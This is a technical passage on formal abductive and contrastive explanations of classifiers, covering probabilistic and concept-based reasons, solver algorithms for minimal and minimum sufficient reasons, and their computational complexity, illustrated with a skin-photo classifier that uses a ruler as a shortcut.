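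### Allowing some exceptions

Probabilistic reasons keep the wide domain but tolerate a few counterexamples. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, study sets that preserve the output with at least a chosen probability, delta (δ), when the other features vary at random:

Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ≥ δ

Allowing some error is meant to make explanations shorter. In an example by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), guaranteeing the approval of a loan takes six conditions, including citizenship and years of employment. An explanation can instead use only two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, with an error of 2%, the share of random applicants meeting both who would be refused.

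With a probabilistic guarantee, adding a feature to the set can lower the probability of the prediction. If all sixteen photos in the ruler example are equally likely, ten of them, or 62.5%, are malignant when nothing is fixed. Fixing the regular border of photo 2 lowers this to 50%, because only photos with a ruler are then malignant. Checking that no single feature can be dropped therefore does not rule out a smaller subset that also works. Izza and colleagues call sets that pass this check locally minimal. In their experiments with decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and related models, these sets usually had no smaller subset that also reached δ. Finding the best probabilistic reasons is much harder for neural networks.

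The probability also depends on which distribution we choose. Koriche and colleagues use a family of distributions that weight an alternative differing in d features in proportion to e^(−σd). With σ = 0, all alternatives are equally likely, and a larger σ concentrates them around the original input. With σ = 3, each yes/no feature changes with a probability of about 4.7%. Photo 2 is then still classified as malignant about 95.5% of the time with no features fixed, so the empty set passes at δ = 0.95. Yet removing the ruler always changes the classification to benign. The concentrated distribution fails for the same reason as the small ball.

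A realistic distribution can hide the ruler in another way. Suppose 98% of the photos that share photo 2's texture, border and hair also show a ruler. Fixing those three features then preserves the output 98% of the time, so a set without the ruler passes at δ = 0.95. If the correlation were perfect, the probability would be 100%. An auditor who wants to know whether the ruler matters has to give photos without rulers substantial weight, even if they are rare in the data.

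### Changing whole regions or concepts

Pixels are awkward features because changing them one by one rarely produces a meaningful alternative. An auditor can instead treat the region containing the ruler as one feature and replace it, for instance with a patch of skin. The domain then contains the photo the auditor cares about, but the guarantee covers only the replacements tried. The replacement itself can also affect the network's output. A black rectangle is a new artefact, and when researchers cropped surgical ink out of skin photographs, the closer framing may have influenced the network.

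*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as features. Each concept is represented as a direction in the network's internal representation of an image, obtained from captions with the help of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. An erasure procedure removes chosen concepts from the representation, and the last part of the network classifies the result. A set of concepts is a sufficient reason if the class stays the same whichever other concepts are erased. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone is sufficient. A person can immediately see from this that the network may be relying on the background, which would be much less obvious from a reason made up of scattered pixels.

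With n concepts there are 2ⁿ combinations to erase. Canizales and colleagues reduce the check for each set to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the output away from the original class. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail if the picture contains a concept that counts against the predicted class. Erasing one concept may also alter the strength of others. Even without these problems, the result would apply to edited internal representations, which may not correspond to any photograph.

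*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) also moves the conditions inside the network, but keeps a guarantee about inputs. It considers networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes. A reason is a set of conditions on the network's internal representation, and every image that meets them, including images nobody has tested, must receive the same class. An auditor still has to work out whether a given prototype stands for a lesion or a ruler. The concept method uses readable names from the start, but a ruler can appear in its reasons only if someone has put "ruler" on the list.

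## How does a solver compute a minimal sufficient reason?

Once the auditor has chosen the domain D, a solver can compute a reason by repeatedly checking whether the output can change while the features in a set S keep their values.

Query(S): ∃x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

If the solver finds such an input x, then x is a counterexample and S is not sufficient. If the solver proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient. D usually contains far too many inputs to run the classifier on each one, so the solver needs the classifier as a formula.

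### Writing the model as a formula

A decision tree is the easiest case. The ruler classifier "R or (T and B)" can be written as a tree that tests for a ruler and outputs "malignant" if there is one. Otherwise it tests the texture and, if this is irregular, the border. Two paths lead to "malignant": a ruler, or no ruler with an irregular texture and an irregular border. A photo is benign exactly when it follows neither path, so negating both gives a formula for "benign", where ∨ stands for "or":

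¬R ∧ (R ∨ ¬T ∨ ¬B)

To check whether {T,B} is sufficient for photo 1, a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy this formula together with T and B. With T and B true, the bracket holds only if R is true, but the formula also requires ¬R. There is no solution, so {T,B} is sufficient. If only T is fixed, the solver finds a photo with no ruler and a regular border, so {T} is not sufficient. On larger formulas, the solver soon reaches a point where no more values are forced. It then tries a value, backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, and records a new condition that stops it from repeating the mistake.

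Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) note in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that this translation takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and that checking sufficiency for a single tree is just as fast. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that we can read all the contrastive reasons off the formula. For photo 1, we negate the two paths to "benign", which gives (R ∨ T) ∧ (R ∨ ¬T ∨ B). Keeping only the conditions in each bracket that photo 1 meets leaves {R,T} and {R,B}, its two contrastive reasons. In general, we must also discard any set that contains another.

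A random forest lets many trees vote. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, turn each path into an implication from its tests to the tree's vote, and add a constraint that counts the votes. A numerical feature needs only one yes/no variable for each interval between the thresholds in the trees, because values within an interval lead to the same votes. In their example, three trees predict heart disease:

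- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and weighs more than 75.
- Tree 3 looks at the arteries if circulation is good and at chest pain if it is poor, and votes yes if it finds the problem.

A patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70 gets two yes votes. The solver receives the three trees, the requirement that at least two of them vote no, and the patient's four feature values. These contradict one another. The solver must keep the trees and the requirement, but it may drop feature values as long as the contradiction remains. It can drop circulation and weight, which leaves blocked arteries and chest pain as a minimal sufficient reason. Existing tools that find minimal contradictory sets for other purposes work here without changes.

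Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of counting votes. In a 2020 paper on "why" and "why not" explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues passed these trees to an SMT solver, which combines a SAT solver's search with arithmetic.

Neural networks also need arithmetic. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs this sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on abductive explanations, describe each neuron with an output y, an auxiliary number s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

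- weighted sum = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y = 0
- if z = 0, then s = 0

If the weighted sum is −3, the switch z cannot be 0, because y would then be −3, and y cannot be negative. So z = 1, y = 0 and s = 3. If the sum is 2, then y = 2 and s = 0. A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Everything except the switches is linear, so such a solver can search for an input that agrees with v on S but scores higher for another class. In the 2018 experiments, a mixed-integer solver found reasons for pictures of handwritten digits, while the SMT solvers found none within an hour.

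Current verifiers for neural networks avoid trying every setting of the switches, usually with a procedure called branch and bound, which is described in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025). The verifier computes a lower bound, over the whole domain, on the margin by which the original class beats every other class. If the bound is positive, the output cannot change. Otherwise, the verifier picks a neuron, splits the problem into a case where the neuron's weighted sum is positive and one where it is not, and computes a bound for each. It continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

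### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to get from single queries to a minimal reason is to start with all features and try to free them one at a time:

```
S ← all features
for each feature i, in some chosen order:
    run Query(S − {i})
    if there is no counterexample:  S ← S − {i}
    if there is a counterexample x: keep i in S and store x
return S
```

The result is sufficient because the algorithm removes a feature only after proving that the remaining features are sufficient. It is also minimal, even though the algorithm makes only one pass, with one query per feature. Suppose it kept feature i because the set at that time was not sufficient without i. Later steps only remove features, and removing features from an insufficient set cannot make it sufficient, so the final set is also insufficient without i.

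For photo 1, which has a ruler, an irregular texture, an irregular border and hair, the result depends on the order:

| Order | Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, T, B, H | R | T, B, H | No | free R |
| | T | B, H | Yes | keep T |
| | B | T, H | Yes | keep B |
| | H | T, B | No | free H: {T,B} |
| T, B, H, R | T | R, B, H | No | free T |
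| | B | R, H | No | free B |
| | H | R | No | free H |
| | R | none | Yes | keep R: {R} |

The algorithm can free whichever of R, T and B it tries first, because the sufficient reason that doesn't include that feature still fixes the output. If it tries R before both medical signs, T and B, it ends with {T,B}, which hides the shortcut. If it tries T or B before R, it ends with {R}. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 reveal the ruler and 8 do not.

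### Choosing the order

When Ignatiev and colleagues freed the pixels of handwritten digits from the top left to the bottom right, the reasons included pixels from the bottom of the image but not the top. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave reasons of a different shape for the same decisions. With the row-by-row order, a ruler along the bottom of a photo would be more likely to end up in the reason than the same ruler along the top. A cluster of pixels in one reason may therefore result as much from the order as from the classifier.

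Most systems choose an order that tends to give short reasons. Wu and colleagues change each pixel on its own, measure how much the network's confidence changes, and free the least sensitive pixels first. On handwritten digits, this order gave reasons averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. It should often leave a strong shortcut until late, which helps to reveal it. But it can fail when several reasons support the decision. On photo 1, no single change affects the class, so a ranking based on the class alone could not distinguish the ruler from the hair.

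An auditor who suspects a feature can have the algorithm try to free it first. This step tests, with one query, whether changing that feature alone can change the decision. If it can't, the algorithm goes on to find a reason without the feature. An auditor who suspects several features should have the algorithm try all of them before any others. The algorithm then keeps at least one suspect feature exactly when changing the suspect features alone can change the decision. For Bob, the applicant who needed either his gender or his rich hometown, the algorithm can free his gender but must then keep his hometown.

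To find a reason that uses the suspect, the auditor should try it last, after the algorithm has freed as many alternatives as possible. This always gives {R} for photo 1, but it isn't guaranteed to find such a reason in general. Suppose a different classifier outputs "malignant" if (R and A) or (T and B), where A is an asymmetric shape, and a photo has all four features. The order A, T, B, R frees A first, which rules out {R,A}, so the algorithm keeps T and B and frees R. The order T, B, A, R gives {R,A}. If the algorithm frees the suspect even when it is tried last, another order may still give a reason that contains it.

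A result by Huang and colleagues shows when the auditor can stop trying orders. If the current set is sufficient but would not be without the suspect, every minimal reason inside it contains the suspect. In the last example, this already holds once the algorithm has freed T, so one extra query then proves that the ruler is relevant.

### Using fewer queries

An image has thousands of pixels, and each query can be slow. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) use binary search to reduce the number of queries. They sort the features so that the ones the algorithm can probably free come first, then test whether it can free a whole batch at once. If it can, they don't need to query each feature in the batch separately. If not, they halve the batch until they find the first feature the algorithm must keep, and continue from there.

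This helps most when the reason is short. For an image of 784 pixels, finding each kept pixel takes about ten queries, so a reason of 20 pixels takes roughly 200 queries, compared with 784 for testing the pixels one by one. A reason of 500 pixels could take several thousand. The reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found for handwritten digits in 2018 were about 500 pixels long. The algorithm by De Palma and colleagues switches between testing features in batches and testing them one at a time.

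QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for problems with contradictory constraints, also divides the features into halves. If one half is sufficient, it discards the other after a single query. Otherwise, it searches each half for the features that must be kept in addition to those kept from the other. The order matters here too, since for photo 1, testing {T,B} first discards the ruler and the hair at once, while testing {R,H} first discards both medical signs. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that in the worst case, the number of queries still grows at least in proportion to the number of features for every known method.

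Grouping pixels reduces the number of features. Bassan and Katz divide an image into regions, which they call bundles, and free or fix each region as a whole. The pixels in a free region can still take any combination of values, so the pixels in the fixed regions together form a sufficient set. Some of those pixels may be unnecessary, because the algorithm has only checked that it cannot free a whole region. If one region contains only the ruler, an auditor can put that region first or last in the order, like any other feature.

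### Finding a minimum reason or all of them

The deletion algorithm finds one minimal reason, which may not be the shortest. To find a shortest reason, called a minimum reason, Ignatiev and colleagues use counterexamples. If changing a certain set of features changes the output, every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from that set. Their algorithm collects these sets, repeatedly choosing the fewest features that include at least one from each set and testing whether they are sufficient.

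For photo 1, it can run as follows:

1. There are no sets to hit yet, so the algorithm tests the empty set. The solver finds a benign photo that differs from photo 1 in the ruler and the border. The algorithm records {R,B}.
2. Both {R} and {B} now hit every recorded set. Suppose the algorithm tests {B}. The solver finds a benign photo without the ruler and the irregular texture, so the algorithm records {R,T}.
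3. The smallest set that hits both {R,B} and {R,T} is {R}. The solver finds no counterexample, so {R} is a minimum reason.

No sufficient reason can be smaller than the smallest hitting set, because each one must contain a feature from every recorded set. A MaxSAT solver can find the smallest hitting set, since it satisfies all the compulsory conditions it is given and as many optional ones as possible. The compulsory conditions are that at least one feature is chosen from each recorded set, and the optional ones are that each feature is left out. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* notes that mixed-integer solvers can also find this set.

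Minimum reasons are often only slightly shorter than minimal ones. For neural networks that predict a politician's party from 16 votes, minimal reasons contained 4.56 votes on average and minimum reasons contained 3.46. A minimum reason also reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut is part of a shortest reason. The ruler in photo 1 is part of one because it takes fewer features than the two medical signs, but a ruler that covers hundreds of pixels might not be.

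When a minimum reason is too hard to compute, a lower bound on its size can show how close a minimal reason comes to it. Bassan and Katz look for single features that can change the output on their own, and for pairs of features that can change it together. Every reason must contain all of the single features and at least one feature from each pair. If this means that every reason has at least five features, a minimal reason with seven is at most 7/5 the size of the minimum.

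A similar loop lists all the reasons. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes a version based on MARCO, an algorithm for listing minimal contradictory sets. Each candidate must be a minimal hitting set of the contrastive reasons found so far and must not contain a sufficient reason already listed. If the solver proves that the candidate is sufficient, the loop adds it to the list. Otherwise, the loop shrinks the set of changed features to a new contrastive reason. After finding {R} for photo 1, the loop excludes every set that contains R, so the next candidate is {T,B}, which is also sufficient. No candidates then remain, so the lists of sufficient and contrastive reasons are both complete.

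Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason for every instance in six datasets, using boosted trees with 50 trees per class. Decisions had an average of 1.8 minimal sufficient reasons in a dataset on loans and 59.2 in one on German credit applicants. For larger models, a full list may be impossible. If a decision has ten contrastive reasons, each a pair of features with no overlap between pairs, then every way of choosing one feature from each pair is a minimal sufficient reason, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. An auditor who only wants to know whether a ruler is relevant can stop at the first minimal sufficient or contrastive reason that contains it.

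### A counterexample for every kept feature

The deletion algorithm keeps a feature only when the solver has found a counterexample. Wu and colleagues point out that each feature in the reason therefore comes with its own counterexample, without extra computation. For photo 1, testing the features in the order T, B, H, R leaves R in the reason, and the counterexample could be a photo with none of the four features.

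The auditor can turn this into a direct test by restoring the kept feature to its original value in the counterexample. As in the proof of the second theorem, this also restores the original class, which proves that the classifier uses the feature. For example, adding a ruler to the empty photo makes the classifier output "malignant", and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on both photos. The auditor has no such quick check for the features that the algorithm freed and has to rely on the solver's proof.

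Counterexamples also help to interpret a reason. Wu and colleagues coloured each pixel in the reason for a handwritten 1 according to whether its counterexample was classified as a 2, a 5 or an 8. The colours show which mistake each pixel prevents. For a skin photo, the auditor could check whether a feature's counterexample looks like a photo. If it is only noise, the domain may be too wide, and the feature may be in the reason only because of impossible images.

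A counterexample may change any feature the algorithm has already freed as well as the kept feature, so it does not show what happens if only the kept feature changes in the original input. For example, the counterexample for R above lacks the irregular texture and border as well as the ruler.

### When the verifier cannot decide

This procedure assumes that every query ends in a proof or a counterexample. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and a complete verifier with a time limit may stop before it reaches an answer. If a query remains undecided, the algorithm has to keep the feature it was testing. The result is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because it may include a feature that could have been removed.

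PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a page of documentation for a software library that explains tree models, contains an example that shows how this happens. A boosted model has three trees and outputs the positive class if their scores add up to more than 0. With two of the four features fixed, the other two can lead to four cases:

| Case | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
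| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score of each tree | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Every total is positive, so the two fixed features are sufficient. A faster check, which *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) calls tree-specific, adds up the lowest score of each tree. The sum is −0.4, although no input produces all three lowest scores at once. The check therefore cannot prove that the two features are sufficient, and an algorithm that relies on it would keep at least one more.

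The same thing happens in neural networks. When Wu and colleagues replaced their complete verifier with an incomplete one, the average reason for a handwritten digit grew from 181 pixels to 331. If a reason computed with an incomplete verifier includes pixels on a ruler, an auditor cannot tell from the reason alone whether the network uses them or the verifier failed to prove that it does not.

If the algorithm keeps undecided features fixed, a feature with a stored counterexample is still necessary, by the same argument as before, and the classifier uses it. A feature without a counterexample remains undecided. The auditor can retry the undecided features with a slower verifier or a longer time limit, starting from the already reduced set.

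De Palma and colleagues label the features in this way but let the undecided ones vary in later queries, which gives the verifier more room to find counterexamples. In their example with nine features, the usual method finds one counterexample and leaves two features undecided, while theirs finds three and leaves one undecided. In an audit, however, a later counterexample may change class because of an undecided feature rather than the one under test. The auditor should therefore restore the tested feature to its original value and run the classifier again. If the original class does not return, the two inputs do not prove that the classifier uses that feature.

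Time limits also make it riskier to test a suspected shortcut feature last. By then, the algorithm has freed many other features, and Bassan and Katz observe that the growing search space slows the verifier. A ruler tested last is therefore more likely to stay in the reason because of a timeout. If the algorithm tests the ruler first, only the ruler is free, so the verifier has the smallest search space and the best chance of reaching a definite answer.

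## How hard is the computation in theory?

When a verifier times out, a better program might have finished, or the problem might be too hard for any program. Complexity theory studies the second possibility. It classifies problems by how fast the solving time grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the classifier and the decision to explain. Theorists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n³. Trying every combination of values for n yes/no features takes 2ⁿ steps, which eventually outgrows any polynomial.

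### What kind of question each task asks

The class P contains the yes/no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, and coNP contains those where every "no" has one. Whether a decision depends on the suspect features is in NP, because a single counterexample proves that it does and can be checked by running the classifier. Whether a set of features is sufficient is in coNP, because the decision must stay the same for every input that agrees with the set, so one counterexample proves that the set isn't sufficient.

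Asking for a small reason combines "there is" with "for every":

∃S with |S| ≤ k: ∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Naming the set S does not settle this question, because somebody would still have to check a for-all claim. Questions of this exists-for-all form make up Σ₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For a neural network with yes/no features, an auditor's questions fall into these classes:

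| Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does this decision hinge on the suspect features? | exists | NP |
| Does the classifier use the ruler on any input? | exists | NP |
| Is this set sufficient? | for all | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | exists-for-all | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Is the ruler relevant to this decision? | exists-for-all | Σ₂ᵖ |

Relevance is in Σ₂ᵖ. The ruler is relevant exactly when some set of features is sufficient with the ruler but not without it, so a proof of relevance includes such a set, and its sufficiency has to be checked.

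A problem in a class is complete for that class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is SAT, which SAT solvers work on. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder, but nobody has proved either.

### Results for each type of model

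*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies the complexity of these tasks for perceptrons (linear models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold), decision trees and ReLU networks. Audemard and colleagues did the same for sufficient reasons in random forests.

| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Find one minimal reason | Is there a reason with at most k features? | Can changing at most k features change the output? |
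|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | P | polynomial time | P | P |
| Decision tree | P | polynomial time | NP-complete | P |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | one coNP check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | one coNP check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

The column on minimal reasons follows from the deletion algorithm, which checks one set for each feature. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a given set is a minimal reason for a random forest's decision is complete for Dᵖ, a class of questions that combine one NP and one coNP condition. The coNP condition is that the set is sufficient, and the NP condition is that removing any feature from it allows a counterexample.

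*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in Audemard and colleagues' proof for minimum reasons and gives a different proof, so the table's entry is still correct.

Small contrastive reasons are easier to find than small sufficient ones. For a single decision tree, an algorithm can read all the contrastive reasons off the formula in polynomial time, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* proves that identifying the relevant features also takes polynomial time. An auditor of a single tree can therefore quickly check whether the ruler is relevant, even though finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard.

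### Why perceptrons are easy

Suppose a perceptron gives the ruler a weight of 4, an irregular texture 3, an irregular border 2 and hair 1, and outputs "malignant" if the weights of the features present add up to at least 5. Photo 1 has all four features and scores 10. In the worst case, every free feature is absent, so a set is sufficient exactly when its own weights add up to at least 5, which can be checked with a single sum.

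Adding features from heaviest to lightest until their total reaches the threshold gives a minimum reason. The ruler alone gives 4, which is not enough, and no other single feature weighs more. The ruler and the texture give 7, so {R,T} is a minimum reason. In general, if the k heaviest features do not reach the threshold, no other k features do. Barceló and colleagues extend this method to negative weights by ranking features by how much each one supports the decision. Features that count against the decision can stay free, because changing them would only strengthen it.

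Unless the empty set is already sufficient, this greedy method always includes the feature with the most support, so it would reveal a shortcut that had the largest weight. But {T,B} also reaches 5 with two features, so another program could return a minimum reason that omits the ruler.

### Why trees, forests and networks are hard

To check whether a set of features is sufficient in a decision tree, a program follows every branch compatible with the fixed features and looks for one that ends in another class. This check is fast, but finding a minimum reason is not, because a tree can encode a covering problem. Barceló and colleagues start with a network of nodes joined by arrows, without cycles, where the problem is to choose as few nodes as possible so that every other node has an arrow from a chosen node. They build a decision tree with one feature per node, in which the sufficient sets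 for the input whose features are all yes are exactly the valid choices of nodes. The deletion algorithm can quickly find a choice from which no node can be dropped, but a completely different choice may be smaller.

For random forests, even checking a set is hard. Izza and Marques-Silva show this by turning any list of alternatives, such as "R or (T and B)", into a forest:

1. For each of the n alternatives, build a tree that votes "malignant" exactly when that alternative is true.
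2. Add n − 1 trees that always vote "malignant".

The ruler rule has two alternatives, so the forest has three trees. If either alternative is true, at least two trees vote "malignant". If neither is true, only the constant tree votes "malignant", and the forest classes the photo as benign.

For a malignant input, the empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula is true for all possible values. If the formula is not always true, some values make every alternative false at once, and finding such values is a SAT problem. A fast check of sufficiency for forests would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. So would a fast way to find one minimal reason, because the empty set is the only minimal reason if the formula is always true, and otherwise every minimal reason contains at least one feature.

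ReLU networks can also compute any logical formula. A neuron that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and one that outputs max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "x₁ and … and xₙ". The hardness results hold even for networks with only a few layers.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues examined what makes a combination of simple models hard to explain. They found that a vote among many trees is hard to explain even when each tree is tiny, but that reducing the number of trees helps. With k trees of m leaves each, a program can go through the mᵏ ways of choosing one leaf from each tree and check which are possible and how the vote turns out. Three trees with eight leaves each give 512 combinations, while a hundred such trees give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For a fixed number of trees, checking a set and finding a minimal reason take polynomial time, so a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow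 ones.

An ensemble of just two linear models loses this advantage. Suppose one model votes "yes" when a sum is above a target, the other votes "yes" when it is below, and a tie counts as "yes". The output is then "no" only when the sum equals the target. Finding a counterexample therefore means choosing numbers that add up to a given total, which is NP-complete.

### Why allowing exceptions makes it harder

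A probabilistic reason, which only has to preserve the output with probability δ, can be harder to check than one that must always preserve it. Checking the probability requires counting the inputs that keep their class, whereas checking sufficiency requires only the worst case. Such counting problems belong to the class #P, which theorists believe is harder than Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete for ReLU networks and even for perceptrons, where checking sufficiency takes one addition. Counting is easy for a single decision tree, because a program can work out how many inputs each leaf covers and add these numbers up.

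Finding a small probabilistic reason combines this counting with a search over sets. Koriche and Bounia (2026) report in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that, for both neural networks and decision trees with d features, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, unless P = NP. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500.

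Looking only for very small reasons is still hard. There are about 8 trillion sets of five features out of 1,000, and Koriche and Bounia cite a result which makes it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. The result applies to neural networks even without exceptions.

Decision trees lose their main advantage once exceptions are allowed. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, prove that no fast algorithm can find even a minimal probabilistic reason for a tree, unless P = NP. The difficulty, as with the regular border of photo 2, is that fixing another feature can lower the probability. In one of their examples, a tree outputs "yes" unless exactly two of its three features are present, and the input has all three. With δ = 0.6, the sets fare as follows:

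| Features fixed | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| all three | 100% |
| any two | 50% |
| any one | 50% |
| none | 62.5% |

The deletion algorithm starts with all three features, cannot drop any single one, and returns all three, even though the empty set also meets the threshold. To find a truly minimal set, a program may have to drop many features at once, and there are exponentially many combinations to try.

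Arenas and colleagues found that this problem does not arise for trees whose separate branches share only a few features, or for monotone trees, where adding a feature never changes "yes" to "no". The ruler classifier "R or (T and B)" is monotone, so dropping one feature at a time would work for it.

For linear models, the problem becomes tractable if the threshold may differ slightly from the requested δ. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an algorithm that picks a threshold at random within ε of δ. It ranks features by how much they support the decision, as in the greedy method, and uses binary search to find how many to fix. It estimates each probability by sampling instead of counting exactly. Sampling cannot reliably determine whether a probability lies just above or just below the threshold, but picking the threshold at random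 makes such near-ties unlikely. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and the inverse of the permitted failure probability. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the same relaxation does not make the problem tractable for decision trees.

Subercaseaux and colleagues also show how much shorter probabilistic reasons can be. In their example, a linear model has 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. One feature has weight 1,000 and the others have weight 1. If all features are present, every minimal sufficient reason contains the heavy feature and 250 others. Fixing the heavy feature alone preserves the output with a probability above 99.9999%. If the heavy feature were a shortcut such as a ruler, it would be obvious in the probabilistic reason, but a sufficient reason would list it among 250 features of little importance.

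### How many reasons there can be

Even when each reason is easy to find, there may be too many to list. Take a classifier that outputs "yes" if most of its 21 features are "yes", and an input where all of them are. Any 11 features fix the output. Ten do not, because the other 11 could all change to "no". So every set of 11 is a minimal sufficient reason, and there are

21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

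of them. This is the most that any decision based on 21 features can have, by Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem on collections of sets in which none contains another. With 101 features, a majority vote has about 2 × 10²⁹ minimal reasons. Yet it is only a perceptron with equal weights.

If one of the 21 features is a shortcut, it appears in 11/21 of the reasons, or about 52%. Five reasons drawn at random would all omit it about 2.4% of the time. An auditor who already suspects the feature needs only one run of the deletion algorithm, with that feature tried last. The algorithm frees the first ten features it tries and keeps the other eleven, so the suspected feature stays in the reason.

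Looking only at the shortest reasons doesn't avoid the problem. All 352,716 reasons here are minimum reasons, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* proves that a single tree can also have exponentially many. A long list takes a long time to write down, so a fairer test is whether the running time is polynomial in the length of the list. In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), de Colnet and Marquis show that an algorithm that lists the minimal reasons for one decision of a tree this efficiently would settle the long-standing open problem of whether all minimal hitting sets of a collection of sets can be listed that efficiently too. The connection comes from the duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons.

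### What hardness means for a trained model

Assuming P ≠ NP, these results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every model of a given type, but they do not show that any particular trained model is hard to explain. The proofs use models built to encode hard computational problems, and a forest trained on medical records may be very different. In the same paper as their hardness proof, Izza and Marques-Silva explain forests of practical size, usually in a fraction of a second. Marques-Silva reports that decision lists and other tree ensembles are also hard to explain in theory but fast to explain in practice, and notes that for a few other families the existing algorithms are slow on large models in practice too. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not identify which properties make a model hard to explain in practice.

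The worst case matters more if someone has built the model to hide a rule, such as a response to a backdoor trigger, because they can choose a structure that is hard to analyse.

Hardness also depends on how many features are free to vary. Testing three yes/no features suspected of being shortcuts takes only eight runs of the classifier, however large the network is. The computation becomes hard in theory when the suspected shortcut covers hundreds of pixels, or when no one has specified a shortcut and the algorithm has to free most of the input.

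### Reasons for the whole classifier

Two papers from 2026 show that a different question is much easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares reasons for a single decision with global reasons, which describe the classifier's average behaviour. The score of a set of features S is the probability that two inputs receive the same class, where the first is drawn at random and the second is drawn at random from the inputs that agree with the first on S. S is a global reason if its score is at least δ.

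For the ruler classifier "R or (T and B)", with all sixteen photos equally likely, the scores are:

| Features fixed | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 53.1% |
| {T} or {B} | 56.3% |
| {T,B} | 62.5% |
| {R} | 81.3% |
| {R,T} or {R,B} | 87.5% |
| {R,T,B} | 100% |

The score for {R} is the average agreement within two groups of photos, those with a ruler and those without. All photos with a ruler are malignant, so they always agree. Of the eight photos without one, two are malignant, so two random picks agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 62.5%. The average is 81.3%. At δ = 80%, {R} is the only minimal global reason, so any correct algorithm reveals the shortcut. By contrast, a solver explaining photo 1 might return {T,B}, which omits the ruler.

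Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another feature never lowers this score, because it splits each group of inputs into smaller groups that are on average at least as uniform. Dropping one feature at a time therefore produces a truly minimal global reason. This procedure takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If a finite dataset supplies the distribution, it takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. The corresponding problem for individual decisions is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a finite dataset.

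At δ = 100%, there is exactly one minimal global reason, which contains every feature the classifier uses. At lower thresholds, there can again be exponentially many.

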